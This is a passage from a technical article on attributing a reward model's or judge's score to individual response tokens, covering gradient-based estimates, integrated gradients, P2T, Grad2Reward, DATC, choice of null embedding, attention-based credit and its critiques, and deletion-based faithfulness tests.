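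They also found that the estimate can fail when effects cancel. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these effects can have opposite signs. For instance, if the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.8, the total is 0.2. If the estimate overstates the indirect effect by 4%, the estimated total is 0.008, which is 25 times too small. A token also influences the reward score through many paths, so estimates of its effect can presumably fail in the same way.

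Despite these failures, the estimate beat the other fast approximations that Kramár and colleagues tried, and they recommend it as a first filter. The user ranks all items by the size of the estimate and computes the exact effect for those at the top. For a 500-token response, checking the top 20 tokens adds 20 forward passes. This removes false alarms but doesn't find tokens that the estimate missed. To look for those, the user can adapt another check from Kramár and colleagues by replacing random groups of low-ranked tokens together. If the score changes a lot, the estimate has probably missed something.

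### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, deals with saturation by averaging gradients along a path from the reference input to the real one. Let $E'$ be the response with every embedding replaced by $e_\varnothing$. The attribution of token $i$ is

$$a_i = (e_i - e_\varnothing)^\top \int_0^1 \nabla_{e_i} r\big(E' + \alpha (E - E')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

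At $\alpha = 0$ the reward model receives only null embeddings, and at $\alpha = 1$ it receives the real response. In between, each embedding lies on the straight line from its null embedding to its real one. In the one-variable example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the full change in $f$.

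Completeness follows from the chain rule. As $\alpha$ increases, the score changes at the rate $\sum_i (e_i - e_\varnothing)^\top \nabla_{e_i} r$, and integrating this rate over the whole path gives the total change:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i = r(E) - r(E').$$

Because all the tokens move together, integrated gradients can also divide credit between tokens that duplicate each other. For example, a response that states its answer twice might have the score $2\,[1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x_1 - x_2)]$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ go from 0 to 1 as the two statements appear. The score reaches 2 halfway along the path, and integrated gradients gives each statement 1 point, while deletion and the plain gradient give each 0.

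In the "not bad" example, the formula $-0.2a - b + 1.8ab$ reproduces all four scores, where $a$ and $b$ are 1 if "not" and "bad" are present and 0 if they are absent. Its gradient at the full text is 1.6 for "not" and 0.8 for "bad", the same as their deletion scores. Integrated gradients gives 0.7 and −0.1, the same as their Shapley values. These matches depend on the formula being linear in each word separately, which a real reward model isn't. Sundararajan and colleagues show that integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree, using a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. When the input changes from a reference of (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients assigns the whole change in output to the first number, while Shapley values assign half to each. The researchers consider a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

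Software approximates the integral with an average over a finite number of points. For $f$, five evenly spaced points give 0.8 instead of 1, and 101 points give 0.99. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the true difference, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because it was highly non-linear. They advise comparing the sum of the attributions with the difference in scores and adding points if the two don't match. Each point takes a forward and a backward pass, so 100 points take about as much compute as 200 forward passes. Replacing each token of a 256-token response in turn and computing the exact change takes 257, so for responses of that length the main reason to use integrated gradients is how it handles interactions, with speed a minor benefit.

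The user must also choose which output to differentiate. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), which compares attribution methods on text classifiers, tests integrated gradients in eight configurations, some using the probability of a class and others the raw output from which it is computed. For a reward model, the raw score is the better choice. If one response scores 5 points more than another, the Bradley-Terry probability that it wins is 99.3%, and the probability curve is so flat there that the gradient of the probability is less than 1% of the size of the gradient of the raw score.

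Integrated gradients has strong theoretical support, but only under certain conditions. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only the one that uses a straight line, as integrated gradients does, always gives equal shares to inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, points out that proofs of this kind fix the class of methods and the path in advance. They don't show that the points on the path are meaningful inputs for a reward model. A vector halfway between the embeddings of a padding token and "Paris" isn't the embedding of any word, and a gradient measured there could reflect behaviour that training never shaped.

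*GrAInS* (2025), which uses attributions to steer language models, found integrated gradients more reliable than plain gradients or SmoothGrad. Sequential integrated gradients, a variant, masks one word and holds all the others fixed while it follows the path, as *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes it. By completeness, the word's attribution equals the change in output from masking it, which one extra forward pass gives exactly, without the need to follow the path.

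### Attributing the score of a reasoning step

Three methods from 2026 use gradients to divide a score among tokens for reinforcement learning. All three start from a gradient at the actual response rather than along a path. P2T (Process-to-Token), from *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, is the closest to the derivation above. It works on the scores of process reward models, which score each step of a response. A step can run to hundreds of tokens, so its score still leaves much of the credit undivided within the step.

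For step $s$, P2T takes the reward model's score of the text up to the end of that step. It computes the gradient of this score with respect to the embeddings of the tokens in the step, and applies the first-order estimate with the padding token as the null embedding:

$$d_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} r(E_{\le s})^\top (e_i - e_{\text{pad}}), \qquad i \text{ in step } s.$$

A token therefore gets a share of only its own step's score. If a wrong figure in step 2 makes step 5 fail, the attribution for step 5 covers only the tokens of step 5, even though the reward model's input also included the wrong figure. P2T also discards the sign of each estimate when it turns the estimates into rewards, but an auditor can keep the signs.

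The paper counts one forward and one backward pass for the whole trace. With ordinary backpropagation, that count is correct only for a single step. A token in step 1 influences the scores of all later steps, and a backward pass from the sum of the scores would mix these influences. Getting each step's gradients separately takes one backward pass per step or a modified pass that blocks gradients from crossing between steps. Either still takes far less compute than replacing every token.

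### Attributing a judge's verdict

A language-model judge has no scalar output to differentiate, but it does assign a probability to each word of its verdict. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, make use of this. Their judge reads a question, a response and one criterion from a rubric, and answers True or False depending on whether the response meets the criterion. The attribution of response token $t$ is gradient times embedding, computed on the log-probability of the verdict token $z$:

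$$b_t = \nabla_{e_t} \log p_{\text{judge}}(z \mid x, y, c)^\top e_t,$$

with $c$ as the criterion. This is the first-order estimate with a zero reference. Zhang and colleagues justify it by noting that the sum of all the $b_t$ approximates the change in log-probability from setting every embedding to zero. That is a much larger jump than replacing one token, and the approximation can be poor. In the "not bad" example, the gradients add up to 2.4 when the actual difference is 0.6. A softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that sum to 1, then converts the $b_t$ into each token's share of the reward.

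The judge's confidence scales every token's attribution by the same factor. When there are two possible verdicts and the judge gives probability $p$ to the one it chooses, the gradient of $\log p$ is $(1-p)$ times the gradient of the log-odds. Suppose two tokens contribute 3 and 1 to the log-odds. At $p = 0.6$, their attributions are 1.2 and 0.4, and a softmax with a temperature of 1 gives them 69% and 31% of the reward. At $p = 0.99$, the attributions are 0.03 and 0.01, and the shares are 50.5% and 49.5%. The split is therefore nearly uniform when the judge is very confident. A lower temperature would sharpen the shares, but no single temperature works well for both high and low confidence. For an audit, differentiating the log-odds directly avoids the problem.

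Grad2Reward computes attributions only for criteria that the judge says the response meets, with one backward pass for each. If a medical answer fails the criterion "tells the user to see a doctor", the method doesn't attribute that failure to any tokens. Some rubrics also include criteria with negative weights that describe faults, such as being too long. If the judge says the response has such a fault, the method attributes that judgment to the words that led to it.

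The judge's prompt during training requires a verdict with no explanation. If the judge first wrote out its reasons, part of the response's influence on the verdict would pass through the words of the explanation. An ordinary gradient can't pass through those words because they are discrete choices, so the attribution would omit that part of the influence. Zhang and colleagues also apply the method to a reward model with a scalar output, where they differentiate the score itself and need no verdict token.

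### Credit for a change in the policy

P2T and Grad2Reward both estimate how much a token contributes to a judgment of the finished text. Hu and colleagues' method, Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment (DATC), measures whether the reward would rise if the policy became slightly more likely to write that token at that point. The result depends on what else the policy might have written there.

DATC works with logits, the raw numbers a language model computes for every token in its vocabulary before a softmax turns them into probabilities. Let $p_t(b)$ be the policy's probability of writing token $b$ at position $t$, and $e(b)$ the reward model's embedding of that token. The calculation has four parts.

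1. One backward pass through the reward model gives $\nabla_{e_t} r$ at every position of the response.
2. For each candidate token, DATC estimates how much better it would score than the policy's average choice:

$$C_t(b) = \nabla_{e_t} r^\top \Big(e(b) - \sum_c p_t(c)\, e(c)\Big).$$

3. The reward gradient in logit space is $g_t(b) = p_t(b)\,C_t(b)/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the scale that GRPO uses to normalise rewards within a group of responses. It gives the direction in which the policy's logits would have to move to raise the reward.
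4. The direction that makes the sampled token $a_t$ more likely is $k_t(b) = \mathbf{1}[b = a_t] - p_t(b)$. It raises the sampled token's logit and lowers all the others. The directional credit is the inner product of the two directions:

$$D_t = \sum_b g_t(b)\, k_t(b).$$

Gradients can't pass directly from the reward model's input back to the policy's logits, because the policy picks a discrete token and small changes in its probabilities don't change which token it picked. Hu and colleagues work around this with a straight-through estimator, in which the forward pass scores the real response and the backward pass treats each input embedding as the probability-weighted mixture of all candidate tokens' embeddings.

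Suppose the policy's candidates after "The capital of France is" are "Paris", "Lyon" and "Rome", with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose also that the inner products of the reward gradient with their embeddings are 1, 0 and −1, and that $\sigma = 1$. The average inner product under the policy is 0.5, so the values of $C_t$ are 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and the reward gradient in logit space is $(0.3, -0.15, -0.15)$. If the policy wrote "Paris", the update direction is $(0.4, -0.3, -0.1)$ and the directional credit is 0.18. If it wrote "Lyon", the credit is −0.27, so making "Lyon" more likely would lower the reward.

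GRPO scales each update by the response's advantage $A$, so the update's predicted effect is proportional to $A \cdot D_t$. DATC gives more weight to positions where this product is large. Hu and colleagues compare it to work in physics, which counts only the part of a force that points along the movement. In one example, a response with a negative advantage concludes from insufficient evidence that Google is the search engine that fits a few initials. DATC gives "Google" a high weight, so training suppresses that word more strongly than its neighbours.

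A token can be important to the score and still have almost no directional credit. With only two candidates, the formula reduces to $D_t = 2p(1-p)^2\Delta/\sigma$, where $p$ is the probability of the token the policy wrote and $\Delta$ is its estimated advantage in score over the other candidate. For example, suppose $\sigma = 1$ and the policy writes a closing bracket with probability 0.999. If omitting the bracket would lower the score by 5 points, its directional credit is about 0.00001, while a word with probability 0.5 and an advantage of 1 point gets 0.25. These values suit training, but an auditor needs to know that the bracket affects the score by 5 points.

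The formula also gives little credit to good tokens that the policy rarely writes, because a small change in a rare token's logit barely changes its probability. With a 5-point advantage, a token gets a credit of about 0.1 at a probability of 0.01, compared with about 1.5 at a probability of one third, where the credit peaks.

The intermediate quantity $C_t(a_t)$ is itself a useful first-order estimate of how much the written token improves on the average of the policy's alternatives, weighted by their probabilities under the policy. It is close to the resampled deletion score from the previous section, except that its probabilities depend only on the text before the gap. It takes one backward pass, while resampling takes several calls per position.

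Like deletion, DATC holds the rest of the response fixed, so it doesn't credit a word such as "However" for leading to a later correction. The derivation also assumes that the logits at different positions are independent, but in a real network every update changes shared weights and so affects all positions.

Hu and colleagues checked the independence assumption on 100 batches of 64 responses. For each batch, they took one real training step with DATC's weights and one with GRPO's equal weights, starting from the same point. They compared DATC's predicted extra gain with the extra gain implied by the actual changes in the shared weights. The rank correlation was 0.62, and the implied gain was higher for DATC in all 100 batches. This is decent evidence that the assumption is workable for one step from that checkpoint. The comparison doesn't test the gradient estimate, since both gains rely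 on the same linear approximation of the reward model.

### Choosing the null embedding

Text has no obvious equivalent of the black reference image, and researchers disagree about the best substitute.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the zero vector because training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a vector of length zero would represent a word with no importance. However, *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no recognisable pattern in its integrated gradients and suggests that the zero vector was the cause. The average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary is another option but, like zero, it is an artificial vector that the reward model never receives as an input.

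P2T uses the padding token to avoid this problem. In Qwen models, the padding token also marks the boundaries between documents during pretraining, so it has a trained embedding, but it almost never occurs inside a reasoning response. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* argues that it therefore carries little content there. The end-of-turn token is also a real token, but it signals that the response is complete, which bears directly on what a reward model judges. Swapping it in therefore adds information instead of removing it. The padding token performed better in the paper's training comparison, which is consistent with this argument.

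Whether padding makes a good baseline depends on the model. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) warns that an untrained padding embedding could by chance lie close to a word with a specific meaning. It prefers a mask token, because training teaches the model that any word could stand there. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) measured a model's output on inputs made entirely of one filler. The output was 0.07 for 100 mask tokens and 1.12 for 100 padding tokens. Nearness to zero matters little for a reward model, whose zero point is arbitrary. But the output for padding also varied with length, which is odd for an input meant to carry no information. It was 1.40 for one token, 0.69 for 50 and 1.12 for 100.

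Most reward models have no mask token to use. Steerling, the model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), learns to fill in masked tokens at every position, so its mask embedding represents missing information. Left-to-right models have no trained equivalent, and according to the paper, they never learned to read zero vectors or padding as missing information. This seems right even for Qwen's padding token, which the model has learned to read as the start of a new document rather than as a position to ignore.

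An artificial null embedding causes different problems in different methods. Integrated gradients runs the reward model on the null embeddings and on points between them and the real embeddings, so strange inputs affect the gradients directly. The first-order estimate takes the gradient only at the real response and uses the null embedding afterwards, in an inner product with that gradient. This estimate can always be computed, but it may be far from the effect of actually making the replacement, and that effect may itself be an artefact of an unfamiliar input.

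This difference makes the first-order estimate easy to check. One backward pass provides the gradients, and trying four null embeddings then takes four sets of inner products. If a token's attribution changes sign or rank between null embeddings, the token needs to be replaced with a plausible alternative word and the response rescored before anyone relies on that attribution. DATC partly avoids the problem by comparing each token with the average embedding of the policy's choices. This average is also artificial, but because the estimate is linear, the result is the same as comparing the token with each real candidate and averaging the results.

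The null embedding, whichever one is used, should replace only the tokens under study. The prompt and the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's should keep their own embeddings. Otherwise, part of the change in score comes from breaking the format the reward model was trained on.

### What the methods require

All gradient methods need the reward model's weights or a service that returns gradients, so an API that returns only a score or a written verdict isn't enough. Rewards from fixed rules, such as running a program's tests, have no useful gradient.

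These attributions are enough for auditing a reward model, but training a policy with them also requires matching the two models' tokens, because the gradients are computed for the reward model's tokens. If the policy writes "unhelpful" as one token and the reward model splits it into "un" and "helpful", one can add the two attributions together. If the policy uses two tokens where the reward model uses one, one must choose how to divide the attribution between them.

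DATC needs a closer match, because it combines the policy's probability for each candidate with the reward model's embedding of the same candidate. Hu and colleagues therefore pair policies with reward models from the same family, such as a Qwen3 policy with a reward model built on Qwen3, and check that the vocabularies agree. They also have to align token positions, since the two models format the same conversation with different templates. Tokens without a reliable counterpart keep the weight they would have under GRPO. Grad2Reward avoids this problem by using a frozen copy of the initial policy as the judge, so the two share a tokeniser.

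## Attribution by attention weights

A reward model computes attention weights whenever it scores a response, so using them for attribution takes almost no extra computation, while gradients require a backward pass. At each position, an attention layer assigns a weight to that position and every earlier one, and the weights at the last position can serve as the attribution. Chan and colleagues use them to divide a score among tokens for training. However, the weights can differ greatly from the tokens' effects on the score.

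### From weights to credit

An attention step starts by computing three vectors at every position: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The weight that position $t$ gives to position $i$ is

$$\alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t^\top k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t^\top k_j/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Position $t$ then receives the weighted sum $\sum_i \alpha_{t,i} v_i$. If the scaled inner products for three positions are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each layer runs many of these calculations side by side, in units called heads, and each head has its own weights.

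Attention-based credit uses only the last layer, and within it only the weights at the final token, where the reward model computes the score. Chan and colleagues average these weights over the heads and rescale them to sum to 1 over the response. With $\bar\alpha_i$ as the average weight on token $i$, the token's credit is

$$c_i = \frac{\bar\alpha_i}{\sum_{j \in y} \bar\alpha_j}\; r(x,y).$$

Suppose the response tokens have a total attention weight of 0.4, with the rest on the prompt, and one response token has a weight of 0.08. That token has 20% of the response's weight, so if the response scores 3, the token's credit is 0.6.

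Chan and colleagues chose the last layer because they consider it the most relevant to the final prediction. They suggest looking at individual heads and layers if some turn out to specialise. Averaging could easily hide a specialised head. If one of 32 heads puts a weight of 0.9 on a false figure and the others put none on it, the average is about 0.03.

The rescaling also discards how much of the total attention weight fell on the response. A response with 90% of the weight and one with 5% can end up with identical token shares. Anyone auditing a reward model should therefore record the prompt's weight before rescaling, especially since reward models can attend too little to the prompt.

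Fast attention code often doesn't store the weights, but recomputing them for one position in one layer takes only one inner product per token and head. Chan and colleagues also tried using the policy's attention weights instead of the reward model's. They expected this to work less well, but thought a capable policy's weights might at least separate content words from filler. The policy's weights don't depend on which reward model scores the response, so they can't explain the score.

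### Every token gets the same sign

Attention weights are never negative, so every token's credit has the same sign as the total score. If a response scores 3, even an incorrect number in it gets positive credit.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but reply that a response with both good and bad parts will score closer to 0, which makes all the credits small, and that their method leaves the best policy unchanged in any case. The first reply works in their film-review experiment, where the reward is a sentiment classifier's output for "positive" minus its output for "negative", so 0 means the classifier is undecided. For a reward model trained on comparisons, the zero point is arbitrary, so a half-good response might score 5 or −5.

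Shifting the arbitrary zero point of the scores can also reverse the sign of the credits. If every score were 10 points lower, the credit for the token with a 20% share would go from 0.6 to −1.4, while deletion scores and gradients would stay the same. Multiplying the shares by the difference between the response's score and a reference input's score would prevent this reversal, but all the credits would still have the same sign.

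The missing signs are in the value vectors. Position $i$ adds $\alpha_i v_i$ to the final token's state, which can raise or lower the score. Suppose there is one head and no further processing, and two positions have weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the inner products of their value vectors with the output weights $w$ are 0.1 and −3, they contribute 0.08 and −0.6 to the score. The second position has a quarter of the first's weight but changes the score by more than seven times as much, in the opposite direction. Computing such contributions for a real reward model would take little extra work, but they would cover only the direct route through one layer. Nadaf found in component-swapping experiments that direct contributions can be a poor guide to a component's full effect.

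### Credit for the full stop

An attention weight belongs to a position, but by the last layer the vector at that position reflects much more than its own token, because earlier layers have mixed in information from the preceding text. Cao and colleagues object to last-layer weights partly for this reason, since much of the processing that determines the score happens in earlier layers.

Their film review, which starts with scenes "initially disturbing to sit through" and ends with a "deeply powerful and moving story", illustrates the problem. The sentiment classifier gave it a score of 10.0, so a uniform split would give each token about 0.6. These are some of the Shapley shares:

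| Word | Shapley share |
|---|---|
| initially | +0.8 |
| disturbing | −0.5 |
| to | −0.1 |
| sit | −1.8 |
| through | −0.8 |
| deeply | +1.8 |
| powerful | +2.2 |
| moving | +4.0 |
| full stop | +0.8 |

The phrase "disturbing to sit through" has a total score of −3.2, but attention-based credit can't give it less than 0. Cao and colleagues report that attention credit is concentrated near the end of the sentence, with a large share on the full stop, while important earlier words get almost none.

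A likely reason is that the classifier processes text from left to right, so the vector at the full stop can summarise the whole sentence, while the vector at "disturbing" can only reflect the text up to that word. If the final position takes most of its information from that summary, a large weight on the full stop accurately describes the last step of the computation, but it is still a bad attribution because the information came from other words.

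The example is only one sentence, and it comes from the developers of a competing method. Their Shapley values also depend on how the classifier scores text with blanks in it. The example is good evidence that the two methods can disagree badly, but weaker evidence that the Shapley values are right. One could test the disputed phrase by replacing "disturbing" with a neutral adjective and scoring the review again.

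### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers debated whether attention weights explain a model's predictions before anyone used them to divide rewards. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied text classification, question answering and language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). Most of their models were recurrent networks that process text in both directions, with a single attention layer on top. They reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

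"Attention is not Explanation" ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient and by how much the output changes when the word is left out. It compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, attention had an average correlation of about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with leaving words out. When the task was to tell hockey posts from baseball posts, its correlation with gradients was only about 0.1. Gradients and leaving words out agreed with each other considerably better on nearly all the datasets.

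Jain and Wallace also tested a simpler model that transforms each word separately before the attention layer, so no information passes between words. In that model, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on film reviews rose to about 0.65. This supports the objection about mixing, because attention weights track the importance of words much better when each position holds information about only one word.

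For the second test, they kept the trained network and changed only its attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often hardly changed the output. They then searched, separately for each text, for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01, and often found them. In one negative review, the model put much of its attention on "waste", in "what a waste of time". Moving the attention to "was" left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital notes, where a few words are decisive and moving attention away from them changed positive predictions.

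Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but disputed the second test. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, so weights that someone inserts by hand for one text may not be weights that any trained model would produce. They also argue that finding alternatives is unsurprising when a classifier reduces a 179-word review to one number. The arithmetic supports this argument, since 179 weights that must sum to 1 and yield a given output can still vary in about 177 independent ways.

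Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The simplest replaces learned attention with equal weights and retrains the model. On two news datasets, this made almost no difference. On one of them, F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.964 to 0.960. They concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped both datasets. On the diabetes task, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so learned attention helped there.

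Another test retrained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. The weights varied a great deal for one class of the diabetes task, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive. They were quite stable on short film-review sentences.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models to imitate the original's predictions while keeping their attention as different as possible. Unlike Jain and Wallace's search, this requires one set of parameters to work for every text. The training succeeded on all four remaining datasets, though for the same change in output, the attention differed less from the original's than it did in the search.

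The last test measures whether attention weights are useful outside the model that produced them. The researchers trained a simple classifier that processes each word without its context and combines the results using fixed weights from elsewhere. Its F1 scores were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
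| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitator with different attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights worked better than equal weights on every dataset, so they carry information about which words matter. The imitator's weights worked much worse, except on the anaemia task. Two models can therefore make nearly the same predictions with very different attention weights, even though only one model's weights identify useful words.

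Later work has narrowed the dispute. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train such imitators for question answering and language inference, but the method failed to produce different attention. Alternative attention weights may therefore be easy to find only in classification. The weak correlations are less disputed. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept them, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) still cites them as a reason to check attention against a model's behaviour before using it as an explanation.

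The remaining disagreement is largely about what an explanation is for. Wiegreffe and Pinter think attention can still provide a plausible account of a prediction, but they say the existence of imitators should make anyone who wants the one faithful account cautious. That caution applies to an auditor of a reward model, who wants a faithful account.

Neither side tested reward models, and a deep transformer differs from a recurrent network with one attention layer. But two of the reasons for caution probably carry over. A reward model also reduces hundreds of positions to one number, and its last attention layer works on vectors that already mix information from many words. The equal-weights test is easy to adapt without retraining, by replacing the last layer's weights at the final position with equal ones and rescoring the response. If the score barely moves, the differences between those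 weights can't explain much of the score.

### Tracing attention back through the layers

Attention rollout addresses the mixing problem by combining the attention weights of all the layers. A transformer adds the output of each attention step to the vector already at that position, so rollout usually counts half of each position's information as coming from the position itself and half as arriving through attention. The matrix for layer $\ell$ is then $\tilde A_\ell = \tfrac12 A_\ell + \tfrac12 I$, where $A_\ell$ holds the layer's attention weights averaged over heads and $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying these matrices from the last layer to the first gives each input token's share of the information at the final position.

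A constructed example with two layers shows the effect. The text consists of "powerful", a full stop and an end marker, and the model computes the score at the end marker. The attention weights are:

| Layer and position | On "powerful" | On the full stop | On the end marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, "powerful" | 1 | – | – |
| Layer 1, full stop | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| Layer 1, end marker | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
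| Layer 2, end marker | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Layer 2's attention weights alone, rescaled over the first two tokens, give the full stop 87.5% of the credit and "powerful" 12.5%. Rollout also accounts for the information from "powerful" in the full stop's vector. It gives 0.31 to "powerful", 0.27 to the full stop and 0.42 to the end marker, so after the same rescaling "powerful" gets 53% and the full stop 47%.

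Attention flow treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the most that could flow between each input token and the output. Both methods ignore the value vectors and the processing between attention steps, and neither can assign a token a negative share.

Relevance propagation does produce negative shares. It starts with the score at the output and works back through the network, dividing each unit's share among its inputs according to how much each contributed. AttnLRP is a version for transformers with special rules for the softmax and for the product of weights and values. It is a modified backward pass, so it takes about as much computation as the gradient methods and, like them, requires access to the model's weights.

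Chan and colleagues suggest a similar method, DeepLIFT, for getting signed credit. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activity on the response with its activity on a reference input and passes the differences back to the tokens. As they say, this takes much more computation than reading off attention weights, but it needs only a few passes through the reward model, far fewer than deleting every token of a long response in turn. In their experiments, Chan and colleagues took attention weights only from the last layer, and Cao and colleagues compared their Shapley values only with that version. Their results therefore don't show whether the weaknesses come from attention in general or from using a single layer.

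## Testing whether an attribution is faithful

Methods that remove text, follow gradients or read attention weights can divide the same score very differently, and there is no list of correct shares to check them against. But an attribution can be tested by its consequences. If it gives most of the score to ten words, removing those ten should lower the score more than removing ten others. The tests below start with the one that takes the least compute. Most published results come from classifiers of text, images or tables and may not carry over to reward models, so anyone who relies on an attribution should run the tests on the reward model it explains.

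### Check the sum

Shapley values, Owen values, integrated gradients and prefix differences should all satisfy completeness, which means that the shares add up to the response's score minus the score of the reference input. If the shares add up to 3.1 and the difference is 2.4, the computation contains a mistake. Integrated gradients may have used too few points, the software may have used the wrong reference input, or the total may have left out score assigned to the chat format's marker tokens.

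The completeness check catches only errors of calculation. Splitting the score evenly across tokens passes it by construction, as does attention-based credit. Deletion scores and gradient times embedding don't have to satisfy completeness, so a mismatch doesn't mean they were calculated incorrectly.

### Delete the top tokens, then keep only those

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two deletion tests that researchers now commonly use. Their benchmark consists of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that justify each label. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that a classifier gives to its predicted class $j$ for text $x$, and let $R$ be the set of words with the highest attributions. Then

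$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus R)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(R)_j.$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the top words are removed, and it should be large. Sufficiency is the fall when only the top words are kept, and despite its name, it should be small. If the probability is 0.9 for the full text, 0.4 without the top words and 0.85 with only the top words, comprehensiveness is 0.5 and sufficiency is 0.05.

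Both numbers depend on how many words count as "top". DeYoung and colleagues therefore average over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They also repeat the tests with random attributions, because removing almost any words from a text does some damage. These are their comprehensiveness results for four of the datasets:

| Task | Random | Attention | Gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
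| Judging film reviews | 0.058 | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 |
| Checking claims against sources | 0.034 | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 |
| Answering questions about a passage | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 |
| Language inference | 0.081 | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 |

The 0.037 for attention on claim checking is barely better than chance. Without the random column, a reader might mistake it for a weak but real result.

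On another dataset, about the results of clinical trials, attention agreed with the passages that people had marked far better than gradients did (0.506 compared with 0.016, where the maximum is 1). Yet attention's comprehensiveness was −0.002, compared with −0.001 for random attributions. The classifier was poor at this task, so this isn't a fair test of attention in general, but it illustrates how an attribution can look right to people without reflecting what the model uses.

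### Adapting the deletion tests to reward scores

A probability always lies between 0 and 1, whereas a reward score has no fixed scale. A drop of 1.4 points may be large for one reward model and trivial for another. One solution is to compare the drop with the margin between two responses to the same prompt. If $y^+$ is the higher-scoring response, $y^-$ the lower-scoring one and $R$ the top-ranked tokens of $y^+$, the adapted measures are

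$$C = \frac{r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^+ \setminus R)}{r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)}, \qquad S = \frac{r(x,y^+) - r(x,R)}{r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)}.$$

Suppose the two responses score 3.2 and 1.2, and removing the top 10% of tokens from the better one lowers its score to 1.8. Then $C = 1.4/2 = 0.7$, so removing those tokens eliminates 70% of the margin. If removing a random 10% lowers the score to 2.6 on average, the average $C$ for random removal is 0.3. Adding 10 to every score or doubling every score changes neither value. If $C$ is above 1, the shortened response scores below the other one.

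Pairs with almost equal scores produce huge ratios, so summing the drops over many pairs and dividing by the sum of the margins works better. Converting the margin to a Bradley-Terry probability would restore the 0-to-1 scale, but the same drop would then count for much less in a pair with a large margin, where the probability curve is nearly flat.

A deletion's effect can also be measured by the change in the response's rank among other responses. For use in training, *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaces a response's score with the share of the initial policy's responses to the same prompt that it outscores. Any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves this share unchanged. If a response outscores 90 of 100 samples before the deletion and 40 afterwards, its share has fallen by 0.5. The paper uses 100 samples per prompt, and by its error bound the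 estimated share is then within about 0.14 of the true one with 95% probability. Sampling takes some computation, but the same samples can be used for every attribution method and every deletion. However, a badly damaged text may score below all 100 samples, and further damage then doesn't change its share.

Because reward attributions can be negative, the test should also cover the tokens with the most negative shares. Removing them should raise the score, or at least lower it less than removing random tokens does.

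### What deletion tests miss

Removing the top tokens together can expose a weakness of deletion scores. When a response states its answer twice, deletion scores may rank neither statement among the top tokens, while Shapley values are likely to put both near the top. Removing both statements lowers the reward model's score, so the Shapley values correctly get a higher comprehensiveness score.

The test can also favour a method for the wrong reason. LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of DeYoung and colleagues' seven datasets. It may be more faithful than gradients and attention, but it may also have scored well because it computes attributions by removing words, as the test does. If a reward model penalises bad grammar, both LIME and the test will count articles as important, because removing them makes the text ungrammatical. Using different fillers for the attribution and the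 test reduces LIME's advantage but doesn't remove it, because both still rely on unnatural text.

This problem is worse for sufficiency, because testing it usually removes most of the text. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) studied sufficiency with four small language models on six text classification datasets, using words marked by people instead of attributions. They expected words with good sufficiency scores to also help a model learn the task, but found no such relation. They conclude that sufficiency largely measures the effect of the removed words. In one film review, the probability of a positive verdict was higher for "the greatest family-oriented" alone than for the whole sentence, because the rest of the sentence lowered it.

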